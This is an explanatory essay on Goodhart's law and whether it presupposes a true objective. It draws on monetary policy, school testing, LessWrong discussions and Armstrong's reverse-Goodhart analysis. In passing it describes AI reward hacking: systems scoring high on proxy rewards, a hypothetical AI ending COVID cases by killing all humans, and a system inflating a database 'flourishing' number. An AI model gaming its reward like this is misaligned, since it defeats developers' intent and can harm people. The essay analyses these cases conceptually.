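# Does Goodhart's law need a true objective? The problem of saying what a proxy is worse than

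## What does Goodhart's law say?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful as a guide once people use it to make decisions. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. Writers on schools, universities and public administration have since taken it up, as have artificial intelligence researchers, who train systems on numerical proxies for what people want. Most of them treat it as one law, but people use the name for at least four different claims. The mildest is that a statistical relationship breaks down, which anyone with the data can check. The stronger claims are about results getting worse, which can only be judged against some standard.

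### From money to measures

In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation and looked for an intermediate target that was easier to manage. Many chose a monetary aggregate, a total of certain kinds of money such as cash and bank deposits. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an account of his own remark, Goodhart recalls that each country tended to choose the aggregate that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes (incomes in current prices), and hence with inflation. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) traces the British evidence for such a relationship to a 1970 paper by Goodhart and A. D. Crockett, whose first results suggested a fairly stable link between money and later changes in output and prices. Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* quotes a follow-up study that judged equations for this link accurate enough to be "a useful guide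 for monetary policy", and then re-examines them using newer data.

By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart allows that the oil shock and the property boom and bust might have disturbed them anyway, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates that the authorities had chosen as targets. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of the paper he gave at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, calls Britain's experience since a change of policy in 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy". It also states the law, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He intended this as a throwaway line, and says that it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

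Goodhart's 1975 sentence is about the link between two published quantities, in his case the money supply and nominal incomes, and it contains no goal. Control does imply that somebody wants something, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, holds that Goodhart implicitly assumed a coherent and well-understood goal. That is a fair description of the central banks, but a person who thought low inflation a foolish aim could still check the sentence by plotting the two series before and after the target came in. The link can break even if it is real. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that such regularities depend heavily on the institutions in force when statisticians collected the data. A new method of control changes those institutions, and people adjust to it.

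The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities. A good measure has to track something, such as how well students learn, so this version assumes there is something behind the figures. But it describes only what happens to the measure and doesn't imply that learning suffers.

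Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, went further and turned the law into a warning about an objective that nobody observes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) starts from a "true, unobserved objective" that captures what developers want. The system actually trains on a proxy reward, a number that developers can compute from human ratings, AI ratings or automatic checks. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy. One of its examples is a self-driving car whose makers want it to drive safely and comfortably, and who train it to imitate human drivers. Goodhart, by contrast, had two published series.

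### A school and its test

Suppose a city ties part of a school's budget to the average mark on a 100-question test that every pupil sits once a year. The city had good reason to choose this test, because in earlier years pupils who did well on it also did well in their later courses.

The average mark, U, is a *proxy*, a quantity that people can measure or write down and that they pursue in place of what they really want. The city really wants the school to educate its pupils well. The *true objective*, V, is the function that would take everything about how the pupils turn out and return a number for how good those outcomes really are. Nobody has written V down. Manheim lists satisfaction with life, fitness for the future job market, curiosity and informed citizenship among the things people want from education, and adds that they often conflict.

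A proxy can differ from V in several ways. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes proxies that leave out some of what matters, proxies that give the right things the wrong weights, and proxies that measure something else that correlates with what we want. The city's test mostly leaves things out, since it covers only what a child can show on paper in an afternoon.

V is an example of a *utility function*, a function that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Neth points out that decision theorists normally treat two utility functions as equivalent if they differ only in zero point and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Believing in V therefore means believing that the outcomes have a ranking and that the gaps between them have definite relative sizes. This is still a substantial assumption, but it doesn't require believing that a school contains 71.3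 units of education. A *standard of comparison* is anything one uses to judge that one outcome is worse than another, so it need not be a utility function. The city could use V if it had it, or a panel of inspectors, or the pupils' own judgment ten years later.

*Optimisation pressure* is how hard and how widely a process searches for outcomes that score high on a given function. A head teacher applies a little by comparing two textbooks and keeping the one whose pupils get better marks, and a lot by trying out hundreds of timetables, dropping art and buying up past papers. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say the problem matters more as this pressure increases, which is why they think it is especially critical for AI.

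The remaining terms come from machine learning. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, which is calculated by a *reward function*. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the system does in each situation. If the school were such a system, the mark would be its reward, and its policy would be the full set of rules about what to teach, to whom and when. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward while failing at what the designers wanted the reward to capture, as a class would if it memorised last year's hundred answers and was then given the same questions.

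### Four claims under one name

Goodhart himself made the *regularity claim*, which is that a statistical link between two quantities tends to break when somebody uses one of them for control. In the school example, marks are linked to success in later courses, and the claim is that this link weakens once the budget depends on marks. To check this, the city needs figures for marks and later success from before and after the change. It doesn't need a view on what education is for, and so doesn't need a standard for judging outcomes better or worse.

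Goodhart's later work keeps to this reading. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, repeat the 1975 wording and model a statistician who fits a prediction formula to past data that nobody had manipulated, then applies it to people who know the formula and can, at some cost, manipulate their own data. The predictions are then too high by an amount they call Goodhart bias, which grows with the weights in the formula and shrinks as manipulation becomes more costly. They measure the damage as prediction error. They need a view about what is good only when they ask how much the manipulation costs society.

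Similar evidence comes from real schools. Mathematics achievement in Chicago's public schools rose by 0.30 standard deviations, or 12 percentile points, between 1993 and 2000, the period Brian Jacob studied. ASCD's *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction* cites Jacob's analysis in arguing that gains on high-stakes tests do not appear to carry over to lower-stakes tests. This mismatch between two sets of scores does not establish whether the children got a worse education.

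The *shortfall claim* is that maximising U yields no more V, and usually less, than maximising V would. This claim needs V as a standard of comparison, but it is weak, close to true by definition, and compatible with a school that improves every year. Neth gives an example with two good things, x and y, which we can treat as the skills on the test and the skills off it. V is their sum and U is x alone. Limited resources keep 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> at or below 20, and neither quantity can go below zero. The school does best with x and y both at about 3.32, for a V of about 6.64. If it maximises U instead, x is about 4.25 and y is zero, so V is about 4.25. That is well below the maximum, but still a small gain if the school began with x and y both at 2, for a V of 4.

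The *decline claim* is that maximising U hard enough makes V fall. It is more alarming than the shortfall claim, which allows V to keep rising, only more slowly. In Neth's example, a school that starts with x and y both at 3 has a V of 6, and loses 1.75 by maximising U. The school that started with both at 2 may also have passed a better point on its way. By adding tested skills and cutting nothing, it could reach x = 4 and y = 2, where V is also 6. Beyond that point, every further gain in x requires a loss in y that lowers V by more than the gain raises it. So the decline claim needs a standard of comparison, a starting point, and facts about how U and V are related in the case at hand.

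The regularity linking a measure to a goal can break down without the goal getting worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, on which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong law, on which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign case, in which the correlation between measure and goal fades to nothing among the highest scorers while the goal itself keeps rising. If this happened among a thousand schools, marks would hardly help a parent pick the best of the top ten, but those ten would still be better on average than the top hundred, so choosing by marks would still help.

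The last claim is the *advice claim*, that one should therefore act in ways less exposed to Goodhart's law. Manheim's suggestions include keeping a measure secret, randomising it, using several at once, and choosing it after the fact. The city could draw a new set of a hundred questions each year from a large bank, or add a second test that the school does not know about. Such remedies have drawbacks (Manheim warns that secrecy undermines trust and the sense of fairness), so the advice needs some standard for judging whether the protection is worth having. It is less clear that the standard must be V, since a city might have good reason not to rely on a single test even if it cannot say what a perfect education is.

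### How a proxy comes loose

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the causes of failure into four mechanisms. They write M for the metric and G for the goal, which are U and V here.

The regressional mechanism needs only an inexact measure. In the simplest model, the measure M is the goal G plus normally distributed noise, so selecting for a high M selects partly for a high G and partly for luck. The school at the top of the city's table is probably a good school that also had a good year. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this does not feel like what the original law was about, and indeed nobody in the model reacts to anything. But the central banks of the 1970s had picked the aggregates with the best records, and some of those records may have been partly due to luck, so this mechanism could explain part of the collapse that Goodhart noticed.

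In the extremal mechanism, selecting for the metric creates conditions in which its earlier relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, an hour of test practice a week may be associated with better learning in every school on record, but none of those schools has tried twenty hours. The relationship may have been a simplification that worked only within the observed range, or the world may behave differently beyond it.

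The causal mechanism involves intervention, whereas the first two need only selection. The person in charge changes the link by acting on the system. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, after which their marks on two previously correlated tests are likely to correlate less. A cruder example is a teacher who alters the grades, which raises M without changing G.

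The adversarial mechanism requires other people with goals of their own. Teachers whose pay depends on the mark may find out the questions and drill the answers, in which case the city's incentive causes the behaviour that spoils its measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras, though they treat the story as historically doubtful.

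All four descriptions assume a goal from the start. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the relationship between a proxy and the goal the optimiser intends, and they acknowledge that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. Their model represents the goal as a function, G, that gives every state of the world a number, but the regulator knows too little to act on it. The noise in a school's mark is the mark minus the quality of its education, so calculating the noise requires a number for that quality.

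## Why does the usual argument for the law seem to run in a circle?

Suppose a critic tells the head teacher that chasing marks is making the school worse. The head can reasonably ask what "worse" means, since nobody has a number for the quality of its education. The critic might point to the share of pupils who finish a later course. But a school could chase that figure too, by steering its weaker pupils into easy courses, and the critic would then need another standard to say what was wrong with that.

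The blogger nostalgebraist described this difficulty in a post on Tumblr. Kaj_Sotala (2020), in *nostalgebraist: Recursive Goodhart's Law*, shared its opening paragraphs that August on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, and a long discussion followed in the comments. It is easy, nostalgebraist observes, to say that being affected by Goodhart's law is bad, or that one should act in ways less subject to it. It can be very hard to explain why to someone who doesn't already agree. In steps, the argument goes like this:

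1. The reason for acting in ways less exposed to Goodhart's law is that the results are worse otherwise.
2. To call results worse, one needs a standard for judging them.
3. Any standard that somebody states will, on close enough examination, have Goodhart problems of its own.
4. So whoever gives the reason must either treat some standard as the true target, or defend it by a further standard, which leads back to step 3.

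In the original version, step 3 covers any standard, stated or not. The narrower version is easier to defend, because nobody can examine a standard closely until someone has stated it.

Strictly speaking, this is a regress, in which each justification needs another. It becomes a circle if the critic returns to a standard already used, such as by defending marks as a sign of later success and later success as a sign of whatever the marks were measuring. Either way, Goodhart's own claim about regularities avoids the problem, because it doesn't involve judging any result to be worse.

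The argument concerns the reasons given for the advice, so the advice could be correct even if nobody can justify it. nostalgebraist still wants to tell people, as well as AI systems, to "chill out" about optimising. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher who commented on the post, notes that nostalgebraist admits to having no good way of convincing people. Another commenter, Dagon, has never found the conversation difficult. Dagon says people readily accept that Goodhart's law might affect their metrics, and the hard part is working out when to re-examine them. But these people presumably already agree about what a bad result would look like, and nostalgebraist was writing about people who don't.

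One might try to reject step 1. Charlie Steiner comments that people can expect a strategy to go badly from a rule of thumb about similar strategies, without explicitly evaluating the consequences. An experienced teacher may well come to distrust test drilling this way. But the teacher still needs a standard, because "go badly" is a judgment about results.

### Alice, Bob and the dollars

Some doubters will accept only a formal example. nostalgebraist imagines one in which Alice follows a cautious heuristic and wins X dollars, while Bob computes the best possible option according to his model of the world and wins a smaller sum, Y, which is objectively worse.

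For example, suppose Alice and Bob each run an ice cream stall. They buy ice creams for $1 and sell them for $3, and unsold ones melt. Bob's model predicts 200 customers on Saturday, so he orders 200. Alice orders 120 because that has usually been about right. Only 110 customers come to each stall. Each takes in $330, which leaves Alice with a profit of $210 and Bob with $130.

This persuades only someone who accepts dollars as the score. Bob might say he gave his 90 spare ice creams to a children's hospital, and that he is happier with his Saturday than with Alice's. Alice's defender must then either insist that only the money counts or find a standard that gives some weight to the children. Neth gives money as one example of what he calls a narrow utility function, which responds to only a few features of the world. People can write such functions down, but Neth finds them less plausible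 as measures of value, at least for most of us.

If Bob does accept dollars as the measure of success, then, as nostalgebraist says, both sides have conceded that there is some function whose global optimum is the one true target. Bob's mistake was also in his forecast of demand. With the correct forecast, he would have ordered 110 and made $220, which is $10 more than Alice. The example therefore gives a reason to be careful with uncertain forecasts, but no reason to avoid maximising dollars. A critic of proxies wanted to show that maximising a number can be bad even when the forecast is right, and no example can show that if we judge the outcome by that same number.

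The concession is perhaps smaller than nostalgebraist suggests. To agree that $210 is better than $130, Bob only has to think that more money is better in this comparison, other things being equal. He doesn't have to think that the richest possible Saturday is the best one. He would need a view closer to that for the example to prove that Alice's way of deciding is better in general.

### From case counts to a good society

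Brendan Long, another commenter, imagines giving money to a charity whose measurable goal is to reduce the official number of COVID-19 cases. The charity could spend all the money on bribing people not to report cases, or on making tests harder to get. We can object to this without a theory of the good, because the donor wanted fewer infections, and a survey team could test a random sample of households to find out how much the official count differed from the real one.

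Suppose, then, that the charity promises to reduce actual infections. Imagine that the disease kills one in 10,000 of the students who catch it and one in 20 of the nursing-home residents. Preventing 10,000 infections among students would save about one life, while preventing 1,000 in nursing homes would save about fifty. A charity that cared only about infections would choose the students. Kaj_Sotala argues more generally, in reply to Long, that reducing cases is probably an instrumental goal, wanted for the sake of something like preventing deaths or helping society, and is in that sense a proxy.

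Deaths prevented would be a better standard, but a government that looked at nothing else might keep schools shut and grandparents alone long after most people thought the harm outweighed the benefit. That judgment appeals to something like a good society, in which people are healthy and also educated, free and in one another's company. A committee could write an index that gave equal weight to health, education and freedom, but someone would probably soon find a policy that scored well on it and that nearly everyone disliked. Kaj_Sotala expects that anyone who traces the chain of goals back far enough is likely to reach something that is no longer well defined.

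The word "proxy" covers different relationships along this chain. Reported cases normally rise and fall with infections, infections matter largely because they cause deaths and illness, and a count of deaths leaves out most of what makes a society better or worse. Evidence can show how reported cases relate to infections and how infections relate to deaths, but it can't settle how many months of school are worth one life, and people with all the same figures may disagree about that.

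Infections failed as a standard because the charity with the better score saved fewer lives, so the critic could cite another number. The critic had no further number to cite against the index, yet people could still see that the policy was bad. Step 3 therefore relies on people's ability to recognise bad outcomes without a formula. This makes the argument fairly convincing as a case that no written standard is final, but much less convincing as a case that people have no standard at all.

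### Unmeasurable, unwritable or missing

What the argument proves depends on why the true objective, V, is out of reach.

V might be definite but impossible to measure, like the exact number of people infected on a given day. A reply under *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, an earlier LessWrong post, describes such a case with a target T and a measure E. Someone who wants to have fun (T) chooses the plan that looks like the most fun (E), because T is hidden at the time of choosing. But the commenter adds that if people could check T only through E, they might struggle to discover that choosing by E disappoints them, so there must be some other way to learn about T, even if nobody can use it to make the choice. This is obvious in the case of fun, since people find out how much they enjoy a party by going to it.

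If V exists but can't be measured, the argument proves very little. "The results are worse" means that V is lower, which is true or false whether or not anyone can check it. The regress is then only about evidence, and people can stop gathering evidence when they have enough for the decision at hand.

V might instead exist but be too complicated to write down, as work on AI often assumes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the objective a developer specifies as only a proxy for the developer's "true intent", because high-level human goals are hard to express precisely in mathematics. Neth also assumes a true utility function that is presumably too complicated to state. Dagon suggests that it could have millions or billions of terms, and that people can't fully access even the part they have settled through introspection.

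The argument is stronger when V cannot be written down. An engineer who must give a machine a formula will then always give it an imperfect one, and anyone who demands a complete written standard before agreeing that the results are worse will never get one. The results are still worse, and people may be able to tell, much as they can recognise a friend's face without being able to describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out. A theorist can also reason about V without writing it out, by proving things about every function that has certain properties.

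The last possibility is that V does not exist. Manheim, who also took part in the LessWrong discussion, objects that calling a goal too complex to understand still implies that it is coherent. He doubts that individuals have coherent goals and is certain that groups do not. To support the claim about groups, he cites Arrow's theorem, which proves that no rule can combine several people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking while meeting a few conditions that seem fair.

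The shortfall and decline claims both compare amounts of V, so without V they have nothing to compare. Some outcomes may still be worse than others. Someone with no utility function may be sure that a flood is worse than a wet afternoon, yet be unable to say how a lost year of schooling compares with ten deaths. But if there is no V, "the results are worse" cannot mean "V is lower", so whoever gives the advice needs to explain what "worse" means in some other way.

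People's behaviour may not reveal whether V doesn't exist or just can't be written down. If a man picks tea over coffee on Monday, coffee over cocoa on Tuesday and cocoa over tea on Wednesday, his preferences seem incoherent. But Dagon points out that no two decisions are exactly alike, so a function with enough unmeasured variables, such as the weather and how well the man slept, could fit all three choices. Manheim replies that such a model predicts nothing, and he doubts that fitting one to an incoherent person would turn up anything useful. Demski grants Dagon's point about behaviour, since any set of actions can be justified by some set of values, but adds that people use more than behaviour to judge what somebody values.

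### Replies to the argument

Long thinks nostalgebraist has skipped a step. He takes Goodhart's law to be about how hard it is to specify a measurable target that matches the true goal, and the failure of measurable goals does not show that every possible goal would fail. This is a fair criticism of step 3, which generalises from the standards people have tried. Long says his own goal is well defined: fewer actual COVID cases, brought about by a method that passes a filter defined by his brain. He needs the filter because, as he says himself, an AI could get the official case count to zero by killing all humans, and that would end actual cases too. The filter must therefore contain his views about death, freedom, honesty and anything else a method might damage. Although Long presents his goal as definite and merely unmeasurable, most of it is in the filter, which he has not written down and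 probably couldn't.

A better candidate for a well-defined goal is something people want for its own sake. Dan Davies argues in his newsletter post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* that a direct measurement of an output one cares about is not a statistical regularity or a proxy for anything, and that nobody can game it. When teachers teach to the test, he would call the fault "not testing the right thing". In *goodhart as epistemologist*, he adds that Goodhart, given his job, could hardly have meant that targets are a bad idea in general.

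The campaign to eradicate smallpox fits Davies's description well. Its organisers wanted nobody to catch smallpox, and they counted the people who did. They could call a fall in infections a success without first agreeing on what a good society is. Somebody could still have asked what eradication was for, but almost any sensible answer (fewer deaths, less suffering, less fear) would have ranked the results in the same order. That seems a good reason to stop the chain of questions there. With COVID, different answers could rank the results differently, because a policy that prevented more infections might also disrupt schooling more. Whether an output can serve as the final standard therefore depends on what else the choice affects. Davies's claim that nobody can game an output holds only for the infections themselves, since officials could leave smallpox cases out of the records, just as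 they can with COVID.

Another commenter, betulaster, accepts that the standard is a proxy and suggests choosing a very good one. As a student, betulaster had passed courses by studying old exam papers and confessed this to a professor, who was unconcerned. The professor said that cheating on a well-structured exam takes enough intelligence that the cheater could have passed fairly. If the city drew its 100 questions from a bank of 50,000 that covered the whole syllabus, memorising the answers might come close to learning the subject. This limits step 3, because a flaw in a standard does no harm if the people pursuing it cannot exploit it. But whether they can depends on who they are. Someone who can alter the marks on the university's computer may be able to cheat on an exam that a tired student cannot. The professor also relied on an idea of passing fairly that did not come from the exam.

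Demski answers Long on nostalgebraist's behalf. He thinks that someone who explicitly points to a "true goal" and a "proxy" has probably written down two proxies of different quality. They can keep writing more faithful proxies, or admit defeat and try to manage without a written function. Demski describes this as basically the whole problem of specifying values in AI alignment. He grants that the post doesn't address the fact that Goodhart's law is more specifically about measurable proxies.

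His description fits the COVID chain, where infections looked like the true goal until somebody asked about deaths. But the words "quality" and "faithful" bring back the old difficulty. If infections are a more faithful proxy than reported cases, they must be more faithful to something, and calling that thing a proxy too only postpones the question. Elsewhere in the discussion, Demski describes a danger that doesn't depend on a permanent true goal. He says it is fine to write a function that approximately represents your preferences, but keeping it after your preferences change creates a risk like Goodhart's. The function would then be wrong by the standard of your current preferences, which need not amount to a fixed function.

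Manheim would exclude the hardest cases, where the goal is unclear or incoherent, from Goodhart's law. He says the problem in these cases is that people are bad at deciding what they want, and that Goodhart's law doesn't really apply until they have fixed that. His example is a young child in a sweet shop who has one dollar and wants everything. No metric for choosing will make the child happy, and Manheim predicts a tantrum whatever the child buys. In his later work on metrics, he describes committees whose members have incompatible goals. There may be no coherent metric that correlates positively with all of those goals. He recommends structured discussion and compromise, and warns that using an incoherent metric is often worse than doing nothing.

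That advice is sensible for a committee, but people cannot always decide what they want before they start. Manheim's own essay *Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals* describes half-formed goals as normal for any complex process and not always a handicap. When he writes, his ideas come together only as they become more concrete.

A proxy can also fail people who haven't decided what they want. Suppose a parent tells the child in the sweet shop to get the most sweets by weight, and the child, who hates liquorice, comes out with a large bag of it. The child had no settled ranking of chocolate, toffee and jelly beans, but preferred any of them to liquorice. Maximising weight led to a worse result by every one of the child's conflicting wishes. This looks very much like Goodhart's law, although there was never a single goal for the weight to stand in for.

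## Which part of the law is true by definition, and which depends on what we value?

If V exists, the shortfall claim needs no evidence. Maximising V gets as much V as circumstances allow, so maximising anything else can't get more. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, calls this a tautology in his forum post *The reverse Goodhart problem*. He thinks people often confuse it with the decline claim, which isn't a tautology because it is false for some pairs of proxy and objective.

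The shortfall claim is true both of a head teacher who gives pupils 99.9% of the best education the school could provide and of one who ruins the school. The decline claim is therefore the one that needs defending.

### One proxy, two objectives

Let x range from 0 to 20, and let U = x. Let V equal x up to 10 and 20 − x above 10. In the school example, x might be weekly hours of test practice, where the first ten hours fill gaps in what pupils know and the rest displace other lessons. Armstrong's construction adds another objective, V′ = 2U − V, which exceeds U by as much as V falls short of it.

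| x | U | V | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 5 | 25 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |

Up to x = 10, V and V′ are indistinguishable because both equal U. Beyond that, each additional point of U lowers V by one point and raises V′ by three, so at x = 15, U is 15, V is 5 and V′ is 25. Someone who maximised U would end at x = 20, the worst possible result for V and the best for V′. V′ might suit a skill like playing the violin, if practice only became really rewarding once the basics were automatic.

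The same construction works for any proxy and any objective. Wherever V is below U, V′ exceeds U by the same amount, so for every objective that U overstates, there is another that it understates. The decline claim therefore can't be true just because U is a proxy, since U is also a proxy for V′ and is equally accurate for both in ordinary conditions.

### Is the pair rigged?

Several commenters thought Armstrong had cheated. One of them takes Goodhart's law to be about the whole set of possible proxies. On this reading, a proxy picked at random from those that have tracked your goal so far will almost certainly stop tracking it near the optimum, and V′ is an exception only because Armstrong used U to define it. Armstrong answered that, given U, either objective defines the other, since V = 2U − V′.

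Another commenter gave an example in which V is human flourishing and U is gross domestic product (GDP). V′ is then "twice GDP minus human flourishing", which is more complicated than V and which nobody wants. Armstrong conceded only that V′ is very slightly harder to define, because it also requires defining U, which is assumed to be easy. Another of Armstrong's posts, *All I know is Goodhart*, uses the example of a nail factory. V is the number of real nails, U is the number of straight pieces of metal, and V′ is twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails. Armstrong says there that objectives like V′ don't really make sense as candidates for what we want.

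The commenters are right that people don't acquire objectives like V′. People want something first and then look for a way to measure it. But this is information about where V came from, and Armstrong's point was that we need some information of this kind. We dismiss V′ for the nail factory because we know what nails are for, not because the algebra rules it out.

A third commenter compared using a proxy to aiming a rifle. The bullseye is at x = 0 and each inch of error loses a point, so V = −|x|. The sights are off by an inch to the right, so U = 1 − |1 − x|. As the shot moves from 0 to 1, U rises from 0 to 1, V falls from 0 to −1, and V′ rises from 0 to 3. V′ scores so high only because its best point is wherever the gun was aimed, and a shooter has to choose the bullseye before firing. The analogy explains well why small errors hurt when the goal has a bullseye, but it is less useful for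 a goal like money, where more is usually better and there is nothing to overshoot.

The most careful defence of the law, proposed by a commenter, starts from the statistical assumption that two quantities should be uncorrelated unless there is a good reason for them to be correlated. A powerful optimiser will push the world far outside the conditions in which people saw U and V move together, and a correlation within those conditions is no reason by itself to expect one far beyond them. So by default the correlation disappears, and V falls back to its average. The commenter accepts exceptions. An object's mass will keep tracking its number of protons and neutrons under very strong optimisation, unless someone makes a black hole, because the laws of physics connect them. "Twice GDP minus flourishing" will keep tracking GDP because GDP is part of it.

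Armstrong called these useful classifications, and they do explain why we should expect a good proxy to become useless. But V need not fall when the proxy becomes useless. If V merely stopped responding to U beyond x = 10, it might stay near 10. For V to fall, its present level must be high compared with what one would find in the strange conditions that the optimiser creates. A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* argues roughly that the law applies when an objective is already unusually high for the universe it is in. That is plausible for human beings, but only because of what they need: air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, which most arrangements of the same atoms would not provide.

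The decline claim could also be treated as an observation. A commenter argues that people in many fields have seen measures diverge from goals in a bad way, and have never seen the reverse. This is some evidence, but people may not have heard about the good cases, because a measure that ruins a hospital makes a better story than one that works surprisingly well. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) avoided this bias in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* by drawing their objectives at random. They built small simulated worlds, such as grids with a cliff along one edge, and drew two random reward functions for each. One served as the true reward, and blends of the two served as proxies. They then trained policies on each proxy with increasing optimisation pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. The figure depends on the worlds and rewards they sampled,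 but it suggests that decline is common, though not the usual outcome for an arbitrary objective.

### A proxy that errs on the safe side

Armstrong also gives a more natural example than V′. A utilitarian, who judges outcomes by people's total or average welfare, might maximise the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy. Armstrong expects a reverse Goodhart problem in this case, and more generally wherever U is a cautious version of V, such as its logarithm. If U is the base-2 logarithm of V, raising U from 3 to 4 to 5 raises V from 8 to 16 to 32.

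The logarithm doesn't show much. As one commenter objected, maximising V and maximising its logarithm lead to the same actions whenever the outcomes are certain, so the acceleration comes only from the units.

The worst-off person is a better example, because the proxy can change what people do. Suppose Ann has a welfare of 2 and Ben has 8, for an average of 5. A policy that lifts Ann to 6 and leaves Ben alone raises the average to 7. If the only way to lift Ann further is to bring both to 6.1, someone maximising the lowest welfare will do it, and the average will drop to 6.1. So V can fall here, and another commenter expected this kind of drop. But the average can never be lower than the lowest welfare, so if the lowest rises to 100, the average must be at least 100. The school example has no such lower limit, so marks can keep rising while education collapses.

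### When maximising the proxy is the right choice

*All I know is Goodhart* uses the symmetry between V and V′ to advise an agent that knows U but not the true objective, V. The difference between the two is W = V − U. If the agent considers any given W exactly as likely as −W, the errors cancel out, and its expectation of V for every outcome is U. It should then maximise U, even though it knows that U is probably wrong.

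In the worked example, an agent that gives V and V′ even odds expects a value of 10 at x = 10 and 20 at x = 20 (the average of 0 and 40), so it should choose x = 20. Many people would prefer a certain 10 to a coin toss between 0 and 40. But if they still prefer it after taking everything into account, 0, 10 and 40 are the wrong utilities for those outcomes, because a utility function is supposed to reflect how its owner would choose between gambles.

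An agent that thinks V somewhat more likely than V′ should still go past x = 10. If p is the probability of V, each step beyond 10 loses p points and gains 3(1 − p) points in expectation, so continuing is better in expectation as long as p is below 75%. At p = 90%, the agent expects 10 points from stopping at x = 10 and only 4 from going to x = 20. An agent should therefore hold back only if it is fairly confident that the proxy errs in the bad direction.

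Armstrong then gives the agent one such belief, that some default policy would yield more V than maximising U would. Suppose the default is x = 10. Moving to x = 20 raises U by 10, so V can be lower there only if W drops by more than 10. Our V fits the belief, because its W goes from 0 to −20. V′ doesn't, because its W goes from 0 to +20. An objective that rose to 15 by x = 20 would also be ruled out, since it would be lower than U but still higher than at the default, and so would its mirror image. The remaining errors are therefore fewer than half of the original errors and mostly negative. They no longer cancel out, so the agent will no longer maximise U blindly. The restriction also tightens as the agent becomes more capable, because a larger rise in U has to be outweighed by a larger error.

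But Armstrong's restriction covers only a single policy. A commenter pointed out that the agent may find a different policy with a very high U, whose errors it has learned nothing about. Ruling out x = 20 doesn't rule out x = 19.9 unless the agent also believes neighbouring values of x have similar errors. Armstrong agreed that a single bit of information can't help much.

### What brings caution back

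In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), Armstrong asks which further beliefs would justify more caution. A robot can move one square at a time along a row of three. The true objective gives a point either for each turn in the left square or for each turn in the right square. The robot assigns a 50.1% probability to the left square being the rewarded one and 49.9% to the right, and can never learn more. Its best plan is to go to the left square and stay there forever.

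Over 100 turns, staying on the left has the highest expected score of the three options, even though ignoring the right square over a difference of 0.2 percentage points looks like a clear case of Goodhart's law. Staying left has an expected score of 50.1. Walking back and forth scores about 25, because it wastes half the turns in the middle. Spending the first half of the time on the left and the second half on the right scores 49.5, which is fairer but slightly worse. Armstrong adds that even someone who cared only about the right square would have accepted the robot's rule in advance, provided they thought left and right were equally likely to be the favourite.

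Most of Armstrong's reasons for caution are ways in which real objectives differ from these two squares. For example, a system that learns what people want will often prefer simple explanations, and what people want is probably complicated, so the system may give the correct objective a very low probability or leave it out. Anyone who cared about that objective would reject the robot's rule in advance, because they would expect to lose. Armstrong thinks this is probably the most important problem to solve.

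The correct objective may also be hard to satisfy. Suppose a system assigns a 95% probability to its correct objective being to help people flourish, and 5% to it being to increase a number in a database labelled "flourishing". If an hour's work gives 1 point on the first objective and 100 on the second, the expected gains are 0.95 and 5, so the system will work on the database. Armstrong proposes rescaling the objectives to a common range. If an hour counted as 1 point on either, the expected gains would be 0.95 and 0.05. Every known way of rescaling introduces some distortion, but Armstrong thinks any of them would remove this problem.

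Armstrong also gives the robot's rewards diminishing returns, so that after n turns in a square, another turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1). With natural logarithms, that is about 0.30 after ten turns and 0.13 after a thousand. Even this slow decline makes the robot keep returning to both squares forever, whatever probabilities above zero it gives them. Armstrong thinks human values also have diminishing returns, so doubling the friendship in a universe wouldn't make up for having no fun.

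How much damage a mistake does also depends on whether one choice can serve both candidate objectives. Suppose another square gives 0.7 points a turn if the left-hand objective is correct and 0.5 if the right-hand one is. The robot expects 0.60 a turn there, against 0.50 in the left square, so it goes there as a compromise. If the square instead gives 1.5 points when the left-hand objective is correct and takes away 0.1 when the right-hand one is, the robot expects 0.70 and still goes there, which does harm if the right-hand objective is correct.

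Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, noted that all this assumes the robot can't find out more about what it should do. If it can, settling on the most likely or average objective is almost always worse than investigating first, and Armstrong agreed. But the conditions are still useful, because each replaces a vague fear of proxies with a specific claim about the true objective that one might believe.

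### Which has the heavier tail?

In his symmetry argument, Armstrong starts from U and asks how V might differ from it. One can also start from V and treat U as V plus an error, as in the regressional mechanism. The option with the highest U will then tend to have a V lower than its U, which statisticians call the optimiser's curse. The size of the gap depends on the tails of the distributions of V and the error, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Human height has a light tail, so nobody is twice as tall as average, while wealth has a heavy tail, so many people are ten times as rich as average.

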